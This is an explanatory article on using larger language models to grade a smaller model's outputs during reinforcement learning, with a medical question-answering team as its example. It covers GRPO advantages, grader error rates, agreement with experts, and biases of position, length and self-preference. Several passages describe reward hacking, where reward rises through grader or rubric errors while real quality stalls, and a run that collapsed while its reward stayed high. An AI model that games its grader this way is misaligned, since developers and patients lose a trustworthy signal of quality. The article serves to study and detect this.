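# Using larger language models to grade training outputs when human experts are scarce

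## How a larger model grades a smaller model's training outputs

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Then, in post-training, the developer adjusts it to give useful, accurate and safe answers, which requires a steady supply of judgements about which answers are good. Doctors, lawyers and scientists are the obvious judges of medical, legal and scientific answers, but few developers can pay for enough of them. Many therefore use a second language model, usually a larger one, as the *grader*. The grader scores each answer, and the developer adjusts the smaller *trained model* to make high-scoring answers more likely. Research papers also call the grader a judge, a verifier or an autorater, and the trained model the policy.

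Suppose a small team wants a model that answers patients' medical questions. The model has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which is small by current standards. The team has 20,000 questions, one server, an account with a provider of larger models, and money for a few hundred *expert labels* (grades from qualified doctors). Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a similar set-up in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts, using one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the grader.

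### Why doctors cannot grade every output

Training needs grades faster than any panel of doctors could produce them. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 outputs for every prompt, so one pass through 20,000 prompts produces 320,000 outputs. The physicians who worked on *ProMedical* (2026), a project on medical grading criteria, needed about 30 minutes to judge one pair of answers against a detailed rubric. At that speed, judging the 320,000 outputs in pairs would take 80,000 hours, or roughly forty years of one doctor's full-time work. Grading is slow in other professions too. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on real occupational tasks, each expert comparison took more than an hour on average.

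Pay for experts varies widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily count of advertised wages by the job board AITraining.jobs, put the median for medicine and nursing roles on 4 December 2026 between $37 and $180 an hour, depending on the platform. Actual pay may differ. If a doctor takes 15 minutes to label one output, 400 labels take 100 hours and cost the team between $3,700 and $18,000 at these rates. Some researchers pay much less; *ProMedical*, for example, paid its physicians $4 a pair, or about $8 an hour. But recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The small team also competes with much richer buyers. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The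 work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

A model's grades cost far less. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions, spent $30.98 on 4,740 judgements by GPT-4o, or about two thirds of a cent each. At that price, grading the whole pass of 320,000 outputs would cost around $2,100, though a grader that checks each criterion in a separate call would cost several times more.

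In some fields the team would need neither doctors nor a grader, because a short program can check the answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, describes a program that tidies the final answer to a mathematics problem and compares it with the known one. For code, a program runs the submission against test cases. Patients' questions have no answer key, unlike multiple-choice medical exams. There are many acceptable ways to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, and an answer can contain the right sentence and then contradict it.

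The right advice also depends on where the patient lives. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 consultations for Japan from HealthBench, a large set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The adaptation required changes to emergency numbers, blood-pressure categories, insurance rules and in places the recommended drug. In a case about cough syrup, changing only the product name in the criterion to the Japanese one would have penalised a true statement about the product's ingredients. The case for model grading rests on the possibility that a grader that reads the whole answer could catch this kind of error, which a fixed rule cannot do.

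### The training loop

The team repeats the following steps some hundreds or thousands of times:

1. The trained model, as it currently stands, writes several different outputs for each prompt in a batch.
2. The grader receives the prompt, one output and the grading instructions, and returns a score. The instructions usually include a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, and sometimes a *reference answer*, a known good answer for comparison.
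3. A script converts the score into a *reward*, a single number, often between 0 and 1.
4. The training software changes the model's parameters slightly, so that outputs with high rewards become more probable and outputs with low rewards less so.

The updated model produces the next batch. No doctor takes part in these steps. The team instead uses its expert labels for testing the grader beforehand and for *audits*, in which a doctor checks selected training outputs.

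The grader can take up as much hardware as the training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which used fine-tuned graders that reason before they score, four machines trained the model and another four ran only the grader.

### How GRPO turns eight scores into an update

Step 4 needs a rule for what counts as a high reward. A score of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, solves this by comparing outputs only with other outputs to the same prompt. Each output gets an *advantage*, which in the form that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out is

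advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards spread around their mean. Suppose the team's model writes eight answers, A to H, to a question about mixing two painkillers. The grader marks each answer out of ten, and dividing the marks by ten gives rewards with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Output | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
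|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Advantage | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Advantage without the division | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities. The update raises the probability of the tokens in G and H and lowers that of the tokens in A to D. A cap limits how far one step can push any token's probability. E and F have no effect because they are exactly average. Every token in an output carries the same advantage, so if H contains a valuable warning and a wrong dose, the update reinforces both.

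When all eight outputs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens most with questions that are far too easy or far too hard. A coarse scale makes ties more common. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* shows how to address this by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader assigns to each. For example, if the grader assigns 60% to a seven and 40% to an eight, the output's score is 7.4.

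Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences when a group's rewards barely vary. If seven answers get 0.5 and one gets 0.6, the higher-scoring answer receives an advantage of about +2.6, more than H received for beating its group's average by 0.4. When a model does the grading, that 0.1 difference may be pure noise. *Olmo 3* drops the division because it gives extra weight to questions whose rewards hardly vary, a related problem. Without the division, the answer that got 0.6 has an advantage of about +0.09 and H has +0.4.

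### When the grader is wrong

A grader can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a bad output, or an unmet criterion, that the grader accepts. A *false negative* is a good output, or a met criterion, that it rejects. The two error rates have different denominators. If doctors label 100 outputs bad and 200 good, and the grader accepts 15 of the bad ones and rejects 20 of the good ones, its false positive rate is 15% (15 of 100) and its false negative rate is 10% (20 of 200).

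One grading mistake changes the advantage of every output in a GRPO group. In the painkiller example, suppose H, the answer that scored 0.9, actually recommends a dangerous combination and should have scored 0.2. Its advantage should then have been about −1.4, but it gets +2, the largest in the group. G, the best answer, gets +1 instead of about +1.9, and E and F lose the small positive advantages they should have had.

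Mistakes like this might partly cancel out over thousands of prompts if they were random, but systematic mistakes are a greater worry. For example, the grader might tend to give extra marks to answers with a long list of cautions, whether or not the cautions fit the patient. These answers would then score above their group's average, so training would make them more common, and the average reward would rise while doctors saw no improvement in the advice. This is *reward hacking*, in which reward rises because of the grader's errors or gaps in the rubric while real quality stalls or falls. It can happen without any intent on the model's part because the update reinforces whatever scores well.

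Reward rises when a model exploits the grader's errors, just as it does when the model improves, so reward alone cannot reveal hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures hacking with a *reference panel*, several stronger models that regrade the same outputs but never supply reward. The panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and a criterion counted as met only when all three agreed that it was. A gap between the training grader's scores and the panel's is a sign of hacking. The paper sensibly treats the panel as a stronger reference rather than as the truth, because all three models can make the same mistake. Comparing the scores would also miss a fault in the rubric itself, since the grader and the panel both use it.

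### From human feedback to rubric rewards

The loop developed from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the first widely used chatbots. People compared pairs of outputs, and developers trained a separate reward model to predict those preferences and score outputs during training. In December 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model compared two answers against a short list of written principles. The model's choices replaced human labels on harmlessness, while people still supplied the labels on helpfulness.

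The phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" dates from 2023, when a Berkeley-led group had GPT-4 score chatbots' answers to a set of 80 multi-turn questions. The group used the scores to evaluate finished models, but such scores can also be used to train a model. By 2025 several groups were training models this way with rubrics written for each prompt, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

For *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI had GPT-4o choose between outputs, then trained on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred output in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The labels are complete before DPO training starts, so no grader runs during it. The developers compared several graders on the same 10,000 prompts, and labels from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and the open Llama 3.1 405B produced models of similar quality. They chose GPT-4o for convenience,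 price and speed.

A year later, *Olmo 3* used a language model to grade outputs during reinforcement learning. About a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts in the reinforcement-learning set for its reasoning models were general chat, where no program could check the answer. For those prompts, the open model Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode switched off, scored each output from 0 to 1, sometimes with access to a reference answer. One of the models trained this way also had 32 billion parameters, so the grader was no larger than the model it graded.

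*DR Tulu* (2025) trains models to write researched reports with citations. Its main experiments used GPT-4.1, but the developers also ran 1,000 training steps in which Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from, wrote the rubrics and did the grading. They concluded that their method does not rely on a stronger model. This may be partly because the rubrics drew on web searches, which supplied facts the grader lacked. A team that grades clinical advice from the grader's memory alone may not get the same result.

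### Scores and written answers

The team could instead have the larger model write 20,000 answers and train the small model to copy them, which is simpler because it needs no loop or rewards. To copy the larger model more closely, the small model can be trained to match its probabilities for each next token, but *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out that many commercial providers do not expose those probabilities. Where they are available, the larger model can also supply them for text that the small model has written. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) describes this technique, on-policy distillation, as a standard part of post-training. It gives guidance at every token, whereas a grade gives one number for a whole answer. A provider's terms may restrict any of these uses.

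Training a model to imitate other models' answers works well early on, but the gains can run out. The first post-training stage of *Olmo 3* used more than two million examples, most with answers written by other models, and produced most of the improvement. But when the developers trained an early 7-billion-parameter version further on answers written by Qwen3 32B, its average across ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead paired each of those answers with a worse one from a tiny model and trained on the contrast, the average rose to 72.9. No grader chose those pairs, so the result isn't evidence about the quality of model grades, but it does show that a model can still learn from comparisons after imitation stops helping.

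*Rubrics as Rewards* offers a more direct test. Using 3,500 HealthBench prompts, Gunjal and colleagues trained one model to copy expert answers and others with GRPO on gpt-4o-mini's scores. The copying model scored 20.4% on held-out HealthBench prompts. The GRPO models scored 23.9% when gpt-4o-mini simply gave a mark from one to ten, 31.7% when it also saw a reference answer, and between 32.0% and 35.9% when it used rubrics. Since gpt-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even then, the advantage did not depend on an exceptionally strong grader. However, gpt-4o-mini also marked the HealthBench answers in the study's main comparison. Part of the lead may come from this overlap, because a model trained on one grader's scores tends to do well when the same grader evaluates it.

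The choice also affects what the medical team's few doctors can check. Written answers are fixed before training starts, so a doctor can read a sample and know what the small model will copy. A grader judges outputs produced during training, by a model that changes with every update, so a grader that is accurate on the first day may not be accurate on the last.

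## Deciding whether a model can stand in for experts

A reward can come from a rule or test that a program applies, from comparison with a reference answer, from a larger model's own judgement, or from an expert. A developer should consider them in that order, because a rule is the cheapest and most predictable and an expert is the most expensive. The medical team can use different sources across its 20,000 questions, and even within one answer. For example, a program can check the arithmetic of a dose while a grader marks the rest.

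### Rules, references, models and experts

Where a rule can check an answer, a model adds little. The rule gives the same verdict every time and cannot favour a writing style. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) scored answers to questions about retail data with both rules and a model, Qwen3.6-Plus. The rules put accuracy at 0.468 and the model put it at 0.473, and the two differed by less than 0.01 on every type of answer. Similar averages don't prove that each answer got the same verdict, but they give a team little reason to pay for a model. Few questions from patients, however, have an answer that a rule can check.

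A grader with a reference answer only has to recognise whether an output matches it, which even people outside the field can do. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes, two authors marked model answers against official ones, with the relevant legal documents at hand, and their verdicts agreed closely. References also save expert time, because one answer can be used to grade all 16 outputs to a question and reused in every later pass. But at 15 minutes each, references for 20,000 questions would take 5,000 hours. The medical team could have experts write them for a small part of its questions, or use official answers where they already exist.

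A model grader without a reference can score any question, even one with many good answers, but nothing guarantees that its scores are right. Expert grading is the standard for testing the other three methods, but it is noisier than outsiders tend to expect, which complicates any claim that a model grades as well as an expert.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure, the percentage of verdicts on which the grader and the experts agree, overstates a grader's skill when most verdicts go one way. HealthBench includes a large set of physicians' verdicts for testing graders, each recording whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians and found that 77% were "met". A grader that always replied "met" would therefore agree with the physicians 77% of the time.

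Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Hisada and colleagues had two physicians apply the same criteria to Japanese consultations, and the physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 items. They would have agreed on about 50% by chance, so kappa was about 0.51. The two people who graded against official answers for *Beyond Case Law* reached 0.88.

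*Macro-F1* gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, however common each is. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses it for this reason and sets out the formula:

F1 for one verdict = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

macro-F1 = (F1 for "met" + F1 for "not met") ÷ 2

For the verdict "met", TP is the number of criteria that both the grader and the expert mark as met, FP the number that only the grader marks as met, and FN the number that only the expert marks as met. The second F1 uses the corresponding counts for "not met". On the HealthBench verdicts, the grader that always replies "met" would get an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and zero for "not met", a macro-F1 of 0.435. The grader in the earlier example, which accepted 15 of 100 bad outputs and rejected 20 of 200 good ones, would get 0.91 and 0.83, a macro-F1 of 0.87. Neither kappa nor macro-F1 shows whether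 a grader errs towards accepting or rejecting, so a team also needs the two error rates.

### How closely graders match experts

If two doctors give different verdicts on a quarter of cases, no grader can agree with both of them on those cases. Any report of how often a grader agrees with experts should therefore include how often the experts agree with one another.

*HealthBench* reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 as a grader, about as good as physicians' agreement with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on openly documented medical models, ran the same test on Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller open model, and also scored each physician against the others. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) had two experts and several models grade answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 law and finance tasks, criterion by criterion. *GDPval* compared its automated GPT-5-based grader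 with professionals who had judged the same pairs of work products. *MKA* (2026) made a similar comparison for professional tasks whose rubrics require computed values, specific fields and explicit formats.

| Source | Field | Grader | Grader with experts | Experts with each other | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MeditronFO* | Medicine, all HealthBench test verdicts | Gemma-4-31B | 0.698 | 0.672 | Macro-F1 |
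| Hisada and colleagues | Medicine, 52 HealthBench cases | Several, in English | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 | Macro-F1 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Law and finance | o4-mini | 0.801 | 0.813 | Macro-F1 |
| *GDPval* | 44 occupations | GPT-5-based | 65.7% | 70.8% | Agreement on pairs |
| *MKA* | Professional tasks, factual criteria | Agent with tools | 96.2% | 99.8% | Agreement on criteria |

In the larger medical set and in *PRBench*, a good grader agrees with an expert about as well as a second expert does, but this doesn't make it as good as an expert. Individual doctors have their own grading habits, so two doctors disagree with each other more often than one doctor disagrees with a consistent grader that follows majority opinion. A grader can therefore agree with doctors slightly better than they agree with one another and still be wrong wherever majority opinion is wrong.

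Parity also depends on the cases and the grader. On the 52 cases that Hisada and colleagues examined, the physicians agreed with each other more than usual, and the graders trailed them by more than five points. In *PRBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.765. The *GDPval* figures are less impressive than they look because the measure counts a tie as half a match with a win or a loss, so a grader that called every pair a tie would score at least 50%.

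The three models on the reference panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* scored between 79.4 and 81.3 macro-F1 (out of 100) against medical and science experts, on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The open model GPT-OSS-120B did equally well, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The paper compares these scores with the expert agreement reported for HealthBench and *PRBench*, but those benchmarks used different answers and criteria. The panel models agreed with one another far more than with the experts. On answers from a small model, each gave the same verdict as the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. The measures differ, but the contrast suggests that strong models interpret the criteria in a way that experts only partly share, so agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right.

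A project can also define success in a way that makes parity easy to reach. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* tested its grader against three chief physicians on 159 items. It accepted the grader if the grader's macro-F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the grader's confidence interval included their average. The second condition is easier to meet on a small test, because fewer items widen the interval.

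### Specialists and borderline cases

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* that most of the early evidence for model graders came from general instructions rather than specialist work. Results from narrow fields are mixed. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a project on German tax law, human graders disagreed substantially on individual statements, but the automated grader's ranking followed their average closely (a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, of 0.718, where 1 means identical order). However, the test covered only 59 evaluations, and an average is easier to match than any one expert because it smooths out individual differences. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears public procurement appeals. Another model's marks on their answers diverged substantially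 from those of the examining committee, which included experienced members of the chamber.

Asking experts whether a grade is acceptable is a weaker test than checking whether they would have given the same grade themselves. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) asked people to grade business cases on their own before reviewing the automated grades. They found 96% of the automated grades acceptable or mainly acceptable, but their own scores correlated with the automated ones at only 0.54, close to the agreement among the human graders.

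Much of the disagreement concerns borderline answers. HealthBench's physicians split on 22.5% of cases overall, but Borgohain and Mariathas found a split in only 1.9% of cases where nearly all verdicts were "met", against 38.5% where fewer than half were. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because near-unanimous verdicts leave little room for a split. Removing the verdicts of seven outlying physicians lowered the overall rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so strict or lenient individuals explain very little of the disagreement. Doctors also disagree when no AI is involved. Borgohain and Mariathas cite work in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed on 75.3% of them, and on 48% of those with borderline cell changes.

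Graders' errors can be concentrated in ambiguous cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), graders classified the accuracy of answers correctly about 96% of the time, but only 60% to 70% of the time on cases the benchmark classes as ambiguous. With the plainest grading prompt, 359 of 406 errors fell on those cases. Overall agreement can therefore look excellent because most of the test was easy. Grading outputs for GRPO training may be harder than the average suggests, since the outputs in a group are often close in quality.

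Physicians were more than twice as likely to disagree when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. The team controls what goes into its prompts, and adding the patient's age and current medicines might bring doctors and graders closer together. However, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

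### Checking an answer and producing one

Model grading rests partly on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it, which holds up reasonably well in mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models on very hard problems, then had them check their own solutions step by step. Each model got a larger share of steps right when checking than when solving. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the result shows only that the models checked better than that.

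*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that whether checking an answer is easier than producing one depends on the task. If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can also check another answer by comparing the two. If a question has many correct answers, checking can be harder than answering, because the writer needs to find only one of them while the checker must judge every borderline case. Patients' questions have many correct answers. A small model can give standard advice for a sprained ankle, but the grader must also decide whether an unusual exercise is safe.

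Checking a fact may also be no easier than recalling it, because confirming that two drugs interact takes much the same knowledge as stating it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which Qwen-2 showed no gap between checking and answering factual questions. The paper links this result to how well the training data cover the facts, and argues that the gap does exist for factual knowledge. Results on common facts are therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on rare diseases or recent guidelines.

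All this suggests that a grader is likely to be unreliable on questions it cannot answer itself. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Before You Judge* with eleven graders, from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.1 405B. Each grader answered questions from 21 tasks and then judged answers that three generally weaker models had given to the same questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the graders' F1 for the verdict "correct" was between 86 and 91 on questions they had answered correctly, but between 33 and 55 on those they had got wrong.

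Much of this gap is misleading. Weaker models usually also fail the questions that the grader gets wrong, so few of the answers in the second group are right, and this kind of F1 falls when right answers are rare. Suppose a grader always accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its F1 is 0.91 when 80% of the answers are right, but 0.39 when only 10% are. When Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the judged answer was right, they found only a weak link between answering a question correctly and judging answers to it well.

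These graders' clearer fault was that they accepted too many answers. On average, the share they marked correct exceeded the true share by 11 to 22 percentage points. The excess was 1 to 7 points on primary-school mathematics and 23 to 36 points on a writing task. Using a larger model did not fix this, since Llama 3.1 405B over-accepted slightly more than Gemma 3 4B. Stronger models have replaced all eleven graders, so these figures may be out of date.

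A gap in the grader's knowledge does the most damage when the model being trained shares it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because their wrong answers often matched its own and so counted as right. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. If the medical team's grader and its small model have both learned the same outdated dose, the grader will reward that dose and mark down the correct one.

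Lin and colleagues propose that the grader first write its own answer and use it as the reference. This raised the correlation between how well models answer questions and how well they grade by 0.35 on average. Developers could then choose a grader by how well it answers questions in the field, which is easier to measure than how well it grades. But the grader's own mistakes also become part of the reference.

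### What a reference answer adds

A correct reference from outside the grader supplies knowledge the grader may lack. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) gave three graders pairs of solutions to competition mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. They counted how often the right solution got the higher score on a scale from one to ten.

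| Grader | With a reference answer | With a general rubric only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.2% | 61.5% |

References narrowed the gap between graders from as much as 28 points to less than three, so a team with good references can worry less about which grader it uses. However, the advantage of references depends partly on the scoring scale. On primary-school problems, Qwen3-8B scored 86.5% with references, but 88.0% without them when its score came from the probability it gave to the word "yes". Ties counted as failures in this test, and a ten-point scale produces more ties than a probability does.

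Giving a grader reference answers changes the kind of mistakes it makes as well as the number. In *Beyond Case Law*, the grader agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It rejected 15% of the answers that the humans accepted and accepted only 3% of those they rejected. It typically rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official one. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Without references, graders give wrong answers too much credit, and with references alone, they penalise correct answers that the references omit. If several painkillers are suitable, a medical reference that recommends one should therefore include a note that the others are acceptable.

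The grader may also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this by replacing the correct name in reference answers with a wrong one and asking graders to mark by the altered key. Grading became much less reliable across a broad set of models because they relied on their prior knowledge instead, and common changes to the prompt did not solve the problem. The graders' knowledge was correct in this experiment and the references were wrong, but the same thing could happen when the reference is right and the grader's knowledge is out of date. A medical team most needs references in such cases, for example after a treatment guideline changes or when an answer includes a local emergency number.

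### Errors that lean one way

Two graders with the same accuracy can push training in different directions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both classified about 96.5% of cases correctly, but about 87% of GLM-5.3's errors were too lenient, compared with 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A grader's severity can also vary by type of criterion. *MeditronFO* regraded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench. Its scores were 6.4 points below OpenAI's published ones on the part of the benchmark that uses criteria agreed by several physicians, but higher than OpenAI's on the full benchmark, so no single correction could fix both.

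**Order.** A grader that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. In 2023 the Berkeley-led group showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent judgments on 65% of pairs and favoured whichever answer came first on 30%. Current graders are far better than GPT-4, so these percentages are out of date, but researchers still correct for order. For its comparisons without a rubric, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* had the panel judge every pair in both orders and averaged the scores. The team's GRPO loop avoids the problem because its grader scores one output at a time, but the problem would arise if the team collected preferences between pairs for DPO.

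**Length.** The same group padded answers by rewording items in a list and adding them again. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version about 91% of the time and GPT-4 about 9%, so this weakness depends heavily on the grader. Grading against specific criteria may also reduce it. In *PRBench*, where o4-mini marked each criterion as met or not, Kimi K2 Thinking gave much shorter answers to finance questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scored about as well. That isn't a controlled test, because the two models' answers differ in more than length.

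A grader that cannot check a claim may rely on how confident it sounds. The over-acceptance that Lin and colleagues measured is consistent with this, but their tests did not vary tone. A team can check for the effect by rewriting a few wrong answers in hesitant and confident versions and comparing the grades.

Model graders often favour text that resembles their own. The grader for *GDPval*, an OpenAI model, agreed less with professionals on work from OpenAI's stronger models than on work from other companies' models. Favouritism may not be the only reason, because strong work is harder to judge. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of financial tasks, GPT-5.2 rated the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers about 0.037 lower than Claude Opus 4.6 did, on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference is small and doesn't show which grader was biased.

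Grader models have generally seen less text in less widely used languages, so they may grade responses in those languages less reliably. Measuring this effect requires comparing the grader's shortfall in each language with its shortfall in English. Physicians working in Japanese with Hisada and colleagues agreed at a macro-F1 of 0.756, so the Japanese criteria were at least as clear to doctors as HealthBench's original ones. Graders working in English were already more than five points behind English-language physicians, so a gap of that size in Japanese would not show that language was the cause.

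Adding more graders has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes, and combining their verdicts can average out only the errors they don't share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language models with specialised models built for scoring. A jury that took the median verdict of the three language models never beat the best single grader, and on one set of essays it was 12.8 points worse. When one of the specialised models was confident and wrong, the jury gave the same wrong answer in 73 of 84 cases.

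### Does training on model grades work?

A grader can be imperfect and still teach. Shen and colleagues tested this in mathematics, where they could check the results against known answers. They had a larger model grade a small model's solutions to questions without labels, a form of distillation in which the small model learns from grades rather than from copied text. The grader could reply only "yes" or "no" to a complete solution. At the neutral setting of a temperature parameter, the reward was

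reward = p(yes) ÷ (p(yes) + p(no))

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the grader assigns to the two words. If these are 60% and 20%, the reward is 0.75. Rewards below a threshold become zero. The grader writes no explanation, so each grade takes a single step of computation.

Qwen3-8B graded the first trained model, the much smaller Galactica-125M. After training to imitate worked solutions, Galactica-125M answered 25.3% of a primary-school mathematics test correctly. Reinforcement learning on 7,356 questions with answer keys raised this to 30.5%, while training on Qwen3-8B's grades alone, with about 385,000 unlabelled questions, raised it to 33.1%. The grader made up for the missing labels but needed about fifty times as many questions. Accuracy was higher still, at 36.0%, when GPT-4 wrote answers to the same unlabelled questions and a program checked the small model's answers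 against them, even though some of GPT-4's answers were wrong. The best result with these unlabelled questions, 40.7%, came from combining Qwen3-8B's grades with a second scorer that had learned from solutions to this problem set.

On harder problems, Qwen3.5-9B graded Qwen3-0.6B. The trained model's accuracy on the 2026 edition of a well-known American competition, the AIME, changed as follows:

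| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 11.5% |
| Answer keys only | 11.0% |
| Grades only, with extra unlabelled problems | 13.0% |
| Answer keys and grades | 15.2% |

The competition has only 30 problems, so these differences are small, but the order was the same in the 2024 and 2025 editions, except that training with answer keys alone beat no training in 2024. Larger trained models gained less. For Galactica-6.7B, adding grades to training with answer keys raised the score by 1.3 points.

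Some runs failed altogether. When CodeGen-350M, another small model, trained on grades alone with the same 385,000 unlabelled questions, its accuracy on a different test of primary-school problems collapsed while its reward stayed high. Mixing in questions with answer keys prevented the collapse. A medical team has few such keys, but even a few hundred questions with checkable answers might be worth including.

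In medicine, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B on grades from GPT-OSS-120B, and Qwen's HealthBench score rose from about 0.23 to 0.316. A different model, GPT-4.1, graded the benchmark, so the gain doesn't come from using the same grader for training and evaluation, a possible problem with the results in *Rubrics as Rewards*. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the score peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. Because a model graded the answers against a fixed list of criteria, these scores don't show that doctors would prefer the new answers.

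### When a model should not be the only grader

A team should keep another source of reward or regular expert checks in any of the following conditions:

- **Experts agree with each other clearly more than with the grader.** The criteria are then clear enough for people to apply, and the remaining errors belong to the grader. If the experts disagree just as much, the team should first clarify the prompts and criteria.
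- **The right answer depends on recent or local facts.** A reference helps only if the grader follows it, so the team should test this with references that contradict what the grader is likely to believe.
- **A single accepted error could cause serious harm.** Suppose 1% of the 320,000 outputs contain dangerous advice and the grader misses a tenth of them. It would then reward 320 dangerous answers as if they were safe, while its overall accuracy could still be excellent.
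- **The trained model is about as good as the grader.** The grader will then mark down some answers that are better than its own. Statistical corrections offer limited help: when a grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, they can at best halve the number of correct labels needed for the evaluation.
- **The grader cannot inspect the whole output.** *GDPval* excluded 12 of its 220 public tasks from automated grading, including some that required internet access or software the grader could not run.
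- **Nothing else in training would reveal a collapse.** In the failed mathematics runs, only the known answers exposed the fall in accuracy. Where no answer key exists, an expert has to read some of the outputs while training is still under way.

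## Writing the grading instructions

A team using a model grader has to tell it what to look for. The grader can give each output one overall score, choose the better of two outputs, or check an output against a rubric. The format affects how much the trained model improves and which shortcuts raise its reward.

### Overall scores, comparisons and rubrics

An overall score needs the least preparation. A short instruction to mark each answer from one to ten works for all 20,000 of the medical team's questions. But this leaves the criteria to the grader, which may apply different ones to two answers to the same question. A doctor who sees a six also cannot tell why the answer lost four marks.

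In a comparison, the grader decides only which of two outputs is better. The result suits DPO, which trains on pairs, but it doesn't show whether either output is good. If both recommend a dangerous dose, the grader still picks one as better. GRPO needs a number for every output, so the grader would have to compare many pairs within each group, which takes much more computation.

A rubric replaces one broad judgement of an answer with several narrow ones, such as whether the answer tells the patient to call an ambulance. A doctor can check each verdict separately, and the criteria are weighted by importance. But someone has to write criteria for every question, and anything the criteria leave out doesn't affect the score.

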